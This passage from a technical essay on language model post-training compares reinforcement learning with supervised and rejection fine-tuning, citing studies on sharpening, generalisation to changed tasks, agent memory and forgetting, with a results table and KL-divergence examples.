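The evidence favours sharpening for the released models tested so far, which have at most 32 billion parameters. It does not settle what much larger runs by the leading companies achieve. The large capability gap between GPT-4o and o3, at almost the same pretraining loss, suggests that sharpening can be very valuable. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning, did extend the range of solvable problems. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number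 of samples.

### Why not simply continue with maximum likelihood?

If it mostly sharpens the model's existing distribution, reinforcement learning should not be expected to beat further likelihood training on the same data, yet it often does. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make this puzzle precise for human preferences. A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and sampling from the language model adds none. Their paper, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proves that RLHF and direct likelihood training give the same result if the reward model and the language model can represent the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum.

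They then investigate which assumption fails in practice by training Pythia models to summarise text. They use DPO as the optimiser for both methods to make the comparison fair. Their results are evidence against several explanations being sufficient on their own, including better regularisation, a computational benefit from fresh samples, and the wider range of data available to a reward model.

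Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a sudoku. A reward model can learn a simple checking rule from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning then has to search only the language models that do well under simple rules, which is a smaller space than direct likelihood training searches. As a rough illustration, the number of examples needed in the theorem by Foster and colleagues grows with ln K, where K is the number of candidates. For a million checking rules ln K is about 14, and for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways of generating answers it is about 693, so learning to generate would take about 50 times as many examples. Swamy and colleagues describe their explanation as the one with the least evidence against it, which is weaker than a proof.

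When a program scores the answers, reinforcement learning also uses information that a fixed set of examples does not contain, because the program can score answers that are not in the fine-tuning data.

Experiments on new tasks also tend to favour reinforcement learning. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) trained models on an arithmetic card game and a street navigation task, then changed the rules or the images. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over to the changed tasks, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) performed poorly on them. On a navigation benchmark, reinforcement learning reached 77.8%, compared with a previous best of 44.0%. The previous best was not the supervised model's result, so the gap does not measure the difference between the two methods. The reinforcement learning runs started from fine-tuned models, because the models needed supervised training to produce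 a stable output format.

*MEM1* (2025) directly compares reinforcement learning with supervised training for an agent that answers several questions in one session. The reinforcement learning model trained on two questions at a time, and the supervised model trained on one, two or three. The scores are the average number of exactly correct answers per session.

| Questions | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
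|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.410 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.709 | 0.433 |
| 4 | 1.120 | 0.626 |
| 8 | 1.870 | 0.027 |
| 16 | 1.900 | 0.000 |

The supervised model did worse even on its training tasks, and it failed almost completely on long sessions. But this result comes from one kind of agent and one set of demonstrations, and better demonstrations might have helped. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can generalise as well as reinforcement learning with enough data from a suitable source.

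The source of the training answers may therefore matter more than the loss. In rejection fine-tuning, the developer samples answers from the model, keeps the correct ones and applies the ordinary next-token loss to them. For each prompt, this fits the model's own distribution conditioned on the answer being correct. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, q\* approaches the same distribution as β shrinks towards zero. In that limit, rejection fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ only in how they approach the target. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* accordingly treats rejection fine-tuning as a strong competitor and trains models with both methods on the same prompts. A developer can run the same comparison before adopting a more complicated reinforcement learning system.

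Training on the model's own answers may also reduce forgetting. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) proposes that, among the many ways to solve a new task, online reinforcement learning favours those close to the original model. Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, to which the base model gives probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001. Keeping only correct samples leaves the first answer with 99% of the probability, and the KL divergence from the base model is 2.3 nats, the smallest possible for a model that is always correct. Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations that always use the second answer produces an equally accurate model with a divergence of 6.9 nats.

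However, a smaller change on the training prompts does not guarantee a small change elsewhere. InstructGPT was also trained on its own answers, with a KL penalty, but it still got worse at reading comprehension. Mixing pretraining text back in reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.
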